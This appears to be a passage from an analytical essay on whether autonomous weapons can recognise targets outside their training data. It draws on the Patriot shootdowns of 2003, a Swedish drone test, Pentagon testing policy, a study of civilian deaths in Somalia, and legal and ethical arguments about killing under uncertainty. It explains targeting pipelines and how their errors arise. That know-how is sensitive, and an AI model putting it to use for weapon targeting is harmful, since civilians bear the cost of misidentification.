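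Descriptions are more promising for ruling out targets when a protected object has a visible sign. The software that found Draper's medical trucks could also make a weapon avoid them if the markings were visible and the model detected them, but it would not protect a family's unmarked van.

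## How mature these methods are for fielded weapons

Before an armed force relies on a recogniser to spare unlisted objects, it needs to know how often the whole weapon, from the sensor to the decision to attack, would accept them as targets where soldiers will use it. Laboratory tests on cropped images of a few vehicle types cannot measure this rate.

A convincing test would use software and a rejection threshold fixed in advance. People other than the developers would choose the non-target objects, including some that closely resemble the targets, and place them in realistic surroundings. The testers would then report how many different objects the weapon encountered, how many it wrongly accepted as targets and how many real targets it missed. Demonstrating a very low false acceptance rate would take thousands of different civilian vehicles.

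### Public evidence of rejection

There seems to be no published operational test that reports how often a weapon, either fielded or under contract, accepts confusers as targets.

Some fielded weapons reject objects that don't match a known target. According to public descriptions of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that entered service in 2005, its radar compares echoes with stored target signatures, ignores those that don't match, such as echoes from cars and buses, and keeps searching. A simple form of open-set recognition has therefore been in service for about two decades, but the descriptions do not include its failure rate. In Afghanistan the rules of engagement required a person to choose each target, so the Royal Air Force bought a version that aircrew could guide with a laser.

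Armed forces have good reason to keep false acceptance rates secret, because an adversary who knew which objects a weapon accepts could build better decoys. The lack of published results is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has run the tests, but it means outsiders cannot check claims that these methods are ready.

The armed forces may sometimes lack the information too. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that a senior US official said weeks later that AI had helped to identify targets in that series of strikes, but that US Central Command later said it "did not know". A spokesperson for the American-led operation told Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, that there was no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. A command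 that is unsure whether software contributed to a strike is unlikely to have good records of the software's errors.

### Making the world nearly closed

Most fielded weapons depend less on recognising the unknown than on limits that keep unknown objects away from them. Suppose a weapon searches an area of A square kilometres for T hours. The area contains d civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and r more enter every hour. If the weapon checks each vehicle once and has a false acceptance rate f, the expected number of mistaken targets is

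f × (dA + rT).

If a weapon searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, with five civilian vehicles per square kilometre at the start and 50 more arriving each hour, it will encounter 600 vehicles. With f at 2 per cent, it would mistake 12 of them for targets. If the commander restricts the search to 4 square kilometres and ten minutes, and arrivals fall to ten an hour because the boundary is shorter, the expected number of mistakes drops to about 0.4. The recogniser's error rate is unchanged, but there are only about 22 vehicles for it to misidentify.

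Restricting the type of target can help even more. The Phalanx gun defends warships by engaging objects that fly towards them at high speed. Very few civilian objects do this, so a crude rule based on speed and direction can work well. The same rule would be useless for choosing among trucks on a road.

These limits are only as good as the commander's knowledge of the area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a report about a test near Bakhmut in about 2024, in which a Ukrainian force sent ten autonomous quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The drones killed two Russian soldiers, according to their manufacturer. With such an instruction, distinguishing lawful targets from protected people depends almost entirely on the choice of area. The drones had no instruction that would have spared a civilian or a wounded soldier there.

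Another common safeguard is human confirmation. The AI Incident Database describes a Ukrainian attack with Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone. Two soldiers checked a building against the drone's images and a digital map and agreed that it was the target before releasing the drone to finish the attack by itself. Because people had chosen the target, the drone did not depend on a target library.

Human confirmation protects civilians less when the person has little information beyond the software's output. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was right, the software correctly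 found a vehicle, but the commander had no good way to tell in time who was inside.

Time pressure makes this worse. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a concern, raised after the Minab strike, that human approval could become a formality.

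### The Swedish drone

A Swedish demonstration shows how such limits work with a modern neural network. In January 2026, a small drone flying over a snow-covered range detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People defined the mission and pressed the start button, and a standby pilot did not intervene, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua's summary of TechRadar's report. The test drew wide attention only in September, when Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone had relied on a map drawn by humans.

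The software came from Scaleout, a company that grew out of Uppsala University. The university confirms in *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) that the company was chosen for a NATO programme. The drone belongs to ALMA, a project by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors to develop cheap autonomous attack drones.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains the steps. A small YOLO network searches the camera images for three types of target: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The software then estimates the distance to each one from its apparent size. The usual formula is

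distance = F × W / w,

where F is the camera's focal length in pixels, W is the known width of that type of vehicle and w is its width in the image. If F is 1,000 and a launcher 3 metres wide covers 30 pixels, it is 100 metres away. The software averages its position estimates over successive detections, giving more weight to confident ones. In the test this located targets to within 1 to 2 metres.

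Next, the software ranks all its detections by a weighted score and sends the drone towards the highest-scoring one. If the drone loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit once a new detection exceeds a confidence threshold.

An unlisted vehicle could cause errors at several of these steps. Suppose the network labels a car 2 metres wide as a launcher. At 100 metres the car covers 20 pixels, so the formula gives a distance of 150 metres. Averaging would not correct this, because the error is the same in every frame. The ranking would not correct it either, because it finds the most important detection without establishing that any of them is a real target. The confidence threshold would help only if the car scored low. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration in which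 the screen showed an identification probability of 89 per cent before an automatic release, but a closed-set classifier can give a score that high to a kind of object absent from its training data.

Scaleout's account does not mention an "unknown" answer or a test with civilian vehicles. An engineering vehicle is also not one of its three target types. The testers may have used the vehicle to represent a launcher, or the accounts may describe different flights. If neither is true, the drone attacked an object that was not in its target library.

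The test is good evidence that a cheap drone can find and pursue a vehicle in fog at −18 °C using only its own computer. It provides little evidence about how the drone would handle unlisted objects, because people had chosen the area and knew what was in it. Scaleout warns that camouflage and new target classes will degrade a model over time, and recommends updating the model in response.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

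During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries had most of the safeguards described above. They defended fixed areas, mainly against missiles, in airspace with far fewer kinds of objects than a road has, and trained crews supervised them. They still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path. The inquiry found that the classification criteria, which covered many such missiles from around the world, were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery also queried the aircraft with an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft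 answer. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF equipment had failed.

The missing answer had much the same effect as a missing entry in Reiter's database. The crew had no proof that the object was friendly, so they treated it as hostile. That inference is reasonable only if every friendly aircraft can answer.

Human supervision did not prevent the error. The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked its normal communications with headquarters, which might have known about the returning aircraft.

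On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that American commanders had responded to the Tornado's loss by keeping launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The people involved did not realise that the order, which removed the new safeguard, would lead directly to a launch.

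In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that it had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and definitely destroyed eight. The board also noted that with about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 batteries, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations, two fatal errors would be a rate of one in a million. A test would need about three million observations without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate was below one in a million.

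### What the Pentagon requires of tests

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version was in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in an agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may have revised it since.

The directive requires realistic tests to show that a weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Senior officials must also approve weapons that select targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this approval, including some supervised defences against incoming attacks.

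The directive's definition of failure lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes, along with decoys and software errors. Designers must keep the probability and consequences of failures low, but the directive sets no maximum false acceptance rate and does not specifically require a novelty detector. A weapon can monitor the time and its own position fairly easily, so it can stop when it leaves its permitted area. If it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher inside that area, nothing triggers the duty to stop unless the weapon can detect that something is wrong.

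More detailed guidance followed in Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in a February 2025 guidebook, which covers tests during development. Both treat testing as continuing after fielding, because new data or surroundings can change how a system performs. The guidebook also treats differences between training data and field conditions as a risk for testers to examine. This is a sensible response to unanticipated situations, but neither document sets a pass mark for rejecting unknown objects.

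The Pentagon also has fewer people to oversee such tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46.

### Why tests cannot sample every situation

Suppose testers identify ten factors that affect a recogniser, such as weather, viewing angle and camouflage, and choose five values for each. Testing all 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) combinations at 100 trials a day would take 267 years. Testers can cover every pair of values from different factors in fewer than 50 trials, which is efficient if most failures involve only one or two factors. Simulation can cover many more combinations, but testers still have to think of the factors, and a list drawn up before 2024 would probably have omitted steel sheds on tanks.

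Testers can estimate how much they have missed, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. Let n be the number of encounters in a test and n₁ the number of kinds of situation that occurred exactly once. The probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind is roughly

n₁ / n.

This is because, if we set aside each encounter in turn, exactly n₁ of them are of a kind that does not occur among the others. If 40 kinds of situation each occurred once in 500 encounters, about 8 per cent of new encounters should be of a kind that the test did not contain.

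The estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same source as the test. It could work for a drone that watches the same roads next week, but it would fail if an invasion emptied those roads and filled the fields with evacuees. A staged test is even less suitable, because the testers chose what happened in it.

### The Airwars study of Somalia

Another way to judge readiness is to examine what happened after armed forces introduced the software. Maven, for example, reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017. A study by Shabibi, which Airwars and the news site The Intercept published on 18 November 2026, compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after.

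Airwars counts reported American strikes from public sources. An earlier article by The Intercept (2020) lists these sources as official statements, local and international news, photographs, videos, social media posts and internal military documents obtained by journalists. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the study. Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

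| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher number of deaths per strike.

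Maven could have caused the increase in strikes, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. But the rules for strikes had also loosened shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Commanders no longer needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve attacks. These changes could explain the increase even if Maven had no effect.

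The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14 to just over 20 per cent. This rise may partly be chance, because with so few strikes the difference has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

The totals also depend on which organization counts the deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* records 45 air and drone strikes in 2018, with two to eight civilian deaths, and up to five more civilian deaths in other American attacks. Unless deaths rose very steeply in 2019, the Bureau must have used stricter criteria than Airwars or different sources.

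The study concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair challenge to claims that it did, but it does not show that AI caused more harm. To show that, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in similar places, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven.

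### The case for readiness

Developers and armed forces have a lot of practical experience. In *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), Scaleout describes its platform for training and deploying models as "field validated" after live exercises with drones. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, argues that rapid updates give an army a lasting advantage. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, developers can adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day. If this holds in combat, a recogniser would spend much less time working in unfamiliar surroundings.

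The Pentagon made Maven a formal programme with long-term status in March 2026. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters. Schuyler Moore of Central Command had earlier called it "exceptionally critical to our function", as Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports. This heavy use is good evidence that commanders find the software valuable, but it doesn't show how often Maven marked civilian objects as targets or how many of those errors people caught.

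A better argument compares an autonomous weapon with the unguided shells it would replace. A drone that attacked the same small area and rejected even half of the civilian vehicles there as targets would probably harm fewer civilians than a barrage, unless commanders sent drones into places they would never have shelled.

The argument is also strongest where the limits are strong. Decades of service are better evidence than any benchmark for a ship's defences against missiles, though few of these defences need sophisticated novelty detection. There is far too little public evidence to show that a drone is ready to search a district full of civilian vehicles. An armed force with good secret results could add to the public evidence by publishing how many kinds of confuser it tested and how many the weapon accepted as targets, without naming the vehicles.

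## Knowing the limits of one's competence as a condition of permissible lethal action

Even without a measured false acceptance rate, one can ask whether it would be wrong to send a drone to search among civilian vehicles. One argument is that it would be, unless someone involved in the attack, or the weapon itself, can tell when the recogniser has met something it cannot judge. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

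1. Killing is permissible only if whoever decides has adequate grounds for believing that the target is liable to attack or is a lawful target.
2. Confidence is such a ground only within the decider's competence, meaning the range of situations in which that confidence is a good guide to the truth.
3. On a battlefield, the decider will sometimes meet situations outside that range.
4. Whoever decides must therefore be able to tell when their competence ends, and must then hold fire or pass the decision to someone competent.

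In the ethics of war, people are liable to attack if they have done something that removes their moral protection against being killed, such as joining an unjust attack. In law, whether someone may be attacked depends mostly on whether they are a combatant or a civilian. The argument works with either test.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about confidence. After its sensor and viewing angle changed, the Air Force recogniser that General Simpson described was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. The same score might have been a good reason to act under the original conditions. Because the score is identical in both cases, someone has to know which conditions apply.

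Making sure that a drone is used only within its competence requires knowing where that competence ends. A critic could object that being within those limits is enough, whether or not anyone can tell, since a drone that encounters only the tanks it was trained on does no harm by being unable to recognise anything else. But unless someone has made sure that it will encounter only those tanks, the drone stays within its limits by luck. This argument does not settle whether the weapon, its operator or the commander who launches it must know the limits.

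### The law's rule on doubt

The closest legal counterpart is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, which the United States has not ratified. Under article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be one.

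Nasu and Watts, two law professors at the US Military Academy, point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the presumption about objects does not cover means of transport, because these are not ordinarily devoted solely to civilian purposes. On this reading, no presumption applies to an unfamiliar truck, although one does apply to the people in it. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, reach a similar level of protection on different grounds. They argue that an attack is unlawful if the attacker unreasonably concluded that the object was a military objective, and that doubt about objects generally calls for the same analysis as doubt about people.

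States also disagree about how much doubt is needed to prevent an attack. Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt". Norway's military manual weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Schmitt and Thurnher set the threshold at doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances.

Until 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status and warned that adversaries might exploit one by hiding among civilians. The revised manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Nasu and Watts object that this presumption applies even when there is no doubt, which goes beyond the treaty. They also consider it unsettled whether customary law, which binds states outside the treaty too, includes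 the presumption. *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* argues that some doubt "almost always exists" and that lawyers cannot tell commanders how much certainty overcomes the presumption.

The wording matters for software because the treaty's rule applies only when there is doubt. A soldier will often notice that a vehicle is unfamiliar, but a closed-set classifier may give the same vehicle a 97 per cent probability of being a T72. That output would not count as doubt, so a weapon that relied on it would not apply the rule. The American wording suits software better because protection is the default, but it helps only if a high score for an unfamiliar object does not count as information that the object is military.

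### Setting a threshold of doubt

Schmitt and Thurnher think that software could in theory compute doubt. It would assign values to what its sensors detect, rating a child-sized target as less likely to be a combatant and one firing a weapon as more likely. People would set the level of doubt at which the weapon must not attack. They might adjust that level before launch, and perhaps during the mission if they learned that displaced civilians had entered the area. Schmitt and Thurnher would accept more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. They expect such a system to be highly challenging to build.

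A simple calculation gives such a threshold. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, and suppose that a wrongful killing is k times as bad as missing a lawful target. Attacking has an expected cost of k(1 − p), and holding fire has an expected cost of p. Attacking is therefore better only if

p > k / (k + 1).

If a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should attack only when the probability that the target is legitimate is above 90 per cent.

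Suppose the weapon reports 95 per cent confidence whenever it is about to attack, and that this is accurate for the kinds of object it knows. But a fifth of the objects are of unknown kinds, and only one in ten of these is a lawful target. The true probability is then

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

The weapon attacks because its 95 percent confidence exceeds the 90 percent threshold, although it should hold fire. Attacking has an expected loss of 9 × 0.22 = 1.98, compared with 0.78 for holding fire. Careful calibration on known objects would not reveal the problem, nor would conformal prediction, whose guarantee covers only objects from the same source as the calibration images.

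If a share u of objects is unknown, the true probability is 0.95 − 0.85u. The table shows how large u can be before holding fire becomes the better choice.

| A wrongful killing is as bad as | Probability needed to attack | Break-even share of unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missed target | 50% | 53% |
| 3 missed targets | 75% | 24% |
| 9 missed targets | 90% | 6% |
| 19 missed targets | 95% | 0% |

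A novelty detector can lower the share of the weapon's targets that are unknown objects. If it wrongly rejected 5 per cent of known objects, it would have to reject about 76 per cent of unknown ones to raise the true probability from 78 to 90 per cent. In Shin and Kim's main tests, which used everyday photographs, the lowest acceptance rate for near unknowns was 60.8 per cent. At that rate, the probability would rise only to 83 per cent.

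The figure of nine is a moral judgement and cannot be derived from tests. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* (2018) asks how people who believe in strict limits on killing should act when they are unsure of the facts. Lazar argues for weighing the probabilities against the moral reasons on each side, rather than applying a fixed standard of certainty like proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial. The required certainty therefore changes with what is at stake, which the formula represents crudely through k.

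In *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War* (2015), Lazar also argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was at the time that the victim was innocent. If so, k should itself rise with the risk, and a commander who underestimates the share of unknown objects also underestimates how wrong the resulting deaths are.

### Sharkey on unforeseen situations

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubts that any threshold could be enough. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argues that robots cannot distinguish civilians from combatants because they lack adequate sensors, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, and common sense about what is happening on a battlefield. Additional Protocol I gives a programmer little help with the definition, since it defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Sharkey's example of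 weak discrimination is the Harpy drone, which attacks radars but cannot distinguish one at an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

Sharkey (2012), in *Killing Made Easy*, adds that there are "an infinite number of circumstances where lethal force is inappropriate". His examples are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. An article for SGR (2019), a British association of scientists, similarly warns of "entirely unpredictable circumstances". Sharkey concludes that states should ban autonomous lethal targeting.

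A single rule, such as "hold fire on anything unlike the training data", can cover infinitely many situations, so their number is not a problem in itself. Sharkey's examples are harder to answer. A burial may involve only armed men with shovels, who would not look new to a recogniser, so a novelty detector could let the attack proceed. To hold fire, the weapon would have to recognise what the men were doing.

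Sharkey's point about definitions is less convincing now, because he was describing software that follows written instructions. A neural network learns from examples and needs no definition of a civilian. A current vision-language model might well describe the scene as a funeral. Sharkey suspected in 2012 that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, but acknowledged that an unforeseen breakthrough could change this. It is still difficult to show that a vision-language model would be right often enough in situations that nobody had tested.

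### The frame problem

In *Robotic Warfare* (2012), Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello argue that robots moved from battlefields without civilians to places where civilians live would have to work out what people believe, want and feel. They connect this task with the frame problem, the difficulty of determining which of countless facts are relevant to a decision.

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, explains the frame problem with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that also contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery without considering that the bomb is on the wagon too, and the bomb destroys it. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour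 of the walls. A third robot can sort relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing everything it should ignore when the bomb goes off.

Klincewicz expects an autonomous weapon to fail either by considering every possible consequence and doing nothing, or by stopping early and possibly missing the one fact that makes the attack wrong. For example, a drone about to attack a missile launcher might check the launcher's shape and position but not whether the people beside it are prisoners.

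Holding fire is a safer error for a weapon than firing wrongly, and the competence argument permits a weapon to hold fire. The weapon does not have to find every relevant fact if it can detect when one may be missing. But detecting this is also a frame problem, because the weapon would have to determine whether the people beside the launcher are relevant before identifying them.

Klincewicz thinks the problem may be soluble. Networks that learn associations might avoid it, because they learn from training data what tends to matter instead of deducing consequences one at a time. If the data are misleading, however, they may learn to treat an irrelevant feature, such as grass, as important. Klincewicz's own objection is that any solution will need very complex software, which will contain more bugs and therefore be easier to hack. An adversary who took control of a weapon could direct it at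 anyone, however well the weapon recognised the limits of its competence.

### Arkin on machines that can wait

The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects machines eventually to do better than soldiers, partly because they need not protect themselves. A soldier may die waiting to find out whether an approaching figure is armed, but an army can accept the loss of a robot. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, lists among the main arguments for such weapons that robots can take more risks to protect innocent people and gather more information before using force. Schmitt and Thurnher add that a robot could hold its fire until someone shot at it, which would remove much of the doubt.

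Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* argues that if robots could follow the law at least as well as soldiers do, there might be a moral requirement to use them, because they would save civilian lives. It describes the research so far as "baby steps" and does not claim that a system is ready for use.

Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the mission's rules and can block the attack. Sharkey objects that the governor has no sensors of its own. It relies on other systems, which did not yet exist, to identify civilians. If the recogniser reports a tank with 97 per cent confidence, the governor would check whether attacking a tank is lawful, but not whether the object is a tank.

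The design also has a number that Arkin calls "guilt". It rises each time the system registers an ethical violation, and once it passes a set maximum, the robot may no longer fire. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and notes that the robot relies on people to report the violations. Because the number rises only after a violation, this mechanism can limit repeated errors but can't prevent the first, so it is no safeguard for a drone that destroys itself in its first attack.

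Waiting is an advantage only if the weapon can detect when it should wait and if waiting produces useful information. A drone could circle a pickup for ten minutes and still see only a tarpaulin. A robot facing a possible gunman can wait to be shot at, but this doesn't work for a drone looking for supply trucks, because their drivers may never notice it.

### Artillery and the knowledge of the user

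An artillery shell cannot identify anything, yet its use is often lawful. A rule permitting only weapons that can detect the limits of their own competence would therefore prohibit artillery shells too.

The condition arguably applies to whoever uses the weapon. A gun crew knows that its shells cannot distinguish between targets and will hit whatever is near the aim point, so the crew or its commander has to find out what is there. The limits of a target recogniser are much harder to predict, because it may work well on a hundred vehicles and then fail on one that looks unremarkable to a person.

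*Known Unknowns* (2021), Arthur Holland Michel's report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that users can know a weapon will sometimes receive data unlike those it was designed for, and that some of these cases will lead to accidents, without being able to predict when or how. The ICRC's 2021 position addresses the same concern by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. This resembles the competence argument applied to the user. It is stricter in one way, because a weapon that reliably held fire in unfamiliar situations could still be banned if its effects were too hard to explain.

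Schmitt and Thurnher also place the responsibility on people. They treat the commander's order to send the weapon into battle as the decisive moment. The commander must understand the weapon's physical limits and the values people have programmed into it, and the legal test is whether the order was reasonable. They assess this by how many of the variables in the area the weapon could evaluate, how accurately it could do so, and how quickly the situation was changing. The longer the weapon operates after its last human instruction, the less reasonable the order generally becomes. Their example is a weapon programmed with a pattern-of-life analysis that is out of date by the time the weapon attacks.

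A commander who knows enough about what the weapon will encounter can therefore meet the condition without a novelty detector, but the less the commander knows, the better the weapon's own detection has to be. If scouts have found only tanks of a type the recogniser handles well in a small valley, the commander has good reason to believe that a short search there will encounter nothing else. In a long search of a busy district, nobody can know in advance what will drive in, so the commander must either keep someone watching who can stop the attack or rely on the drone to detect unfamiliar objects.

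### Soldiers who misjudge their limits

Soldiers do not always know their limits either. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 Americans, nearly a quarter of U.S. combat deaths. In April 1994, two American fighter pilots flew past two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing 26 people. The Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks, which changed their outline much as fuel drums changed the T72's outline in SAIP's test.

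More time to observe a target does not always prevent misidentification. On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, concluded that its driver was preparing a bomb attack, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation and had been carrying water containers. Larry Lewis, who has analysed civilian-harm incidents for the US military, attributes to misidentification about half of the incidents that American forces caused in Afghanistan.

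None of this gives an error rate to compare with a machine's. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That count excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and it is not a misidentification rate. In the comparison with Maven, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, but this does not show how often they mistook something else for a tank.

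People are also poor judges of how likely they are to be right. In a 1977 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people answered general-knowledge questions and gave the odds that they were right. When they put the odds at 100 to 1, they were right only about three-quarters of the time. Soldiers identifying vehicles may do better, since they have training and more at stake.

Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that the law requires people and machines to be reasonable, not perfect. This is a good objection to a competence argument that requires a weapon to detect its limits perfectly, but a much weaker one if the weapon only has to detect them about as well as a reasonable soldier would detect their own. Making that comparison would require testing weapons and soldiers on the same unfamiliar objects, and no such test seems to be public.

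Even with equal error rates, machines and soldiers could cause harm in different patterns. Suppose 100 soldiers each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a new kind of farm trailer for a launcher, independently of one another. About ten will make the mistake. Now suppose 100 drones run the same software, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it always makes the mistake and a 90 per cent chance that it never does. The average is also ten, but either all 100 drones will make the mistake or none will. The shared error is easier to correct once someone discovers it, but it could kill many more people before then.

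The weapon could also pass doubtful cases to a human. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told the magazine that this safeguard is an illusion, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software. Passing a case to a human meets the condition only if that person has the time and information to judge it better than the machine could.

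### The cost of holding fire

Abstention can also lead to deaths. If a drone holds fire on a real missile launcher because a camouflage net makes it look unfamiliar, the launcher may then hit a town. The people who would die there have as strong a claim to protection as the people near the launcher.

The threshold can take this into account. If missing the launcher would be a third as bad as a wrongful killing, k is 3 and an attack requires a probability of only 75 per cent. In the earlier example the true probability was 78 per cent, so attacking would be right. Many philosophers would still set k higher than a count of lives suggests, because they consider killing worse than failing to prevent a death.

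Even when the harm of holding fire justifies a lower threshold, the weapon's confidence must be accurate, which requires knowing what share of objects are unfamiliar. If that share rose from a fifth to a half, the true probability would fall to 52.5 per cent and the attack would be wrong again, but the weapon's reported confidence would still be 95 per cent.

The alternative to an autonomous attack may also be an attack that does more harm to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that article 57 forbids using an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and without significant risk to its operator. By the same reasoning, a ban on autonomous weapons could harm civilians if it left only a less discriminating weapon to a commander who was going to attack anyway.

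### The UN talks and AI developers in late 2026

The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Its 128 member states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and to have government experts report in 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding and attributes the weak result to opposition from major arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Ziegler (2026) also calls the consensus minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

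The conference made decisions by consensus, which let Russia block formal negotiations all week, so the talks continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Brazil, Ireland, Austria and Belgium wanted rules but softened their demands in the final hours for fear of getting nothing. The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year and said it regretted the outcome. A treaty requirement that users be able to predict a weapon's effects is therefore unlikely before 2028, though states can adopt the same requirement for their own forces.

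In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, although such weapons might eventually prove critical for national defence. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon that month instead left the judgement about reliability largely to the Pentagon's rules and tests. It ruled out using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and referred to the testing required by Directive 3000.09. Both positions are nine months old, and models have improved considerably since. Both also concern large general models, whereas the drones in Ukraine and the Swedish test ran small recognition networks from other developers.
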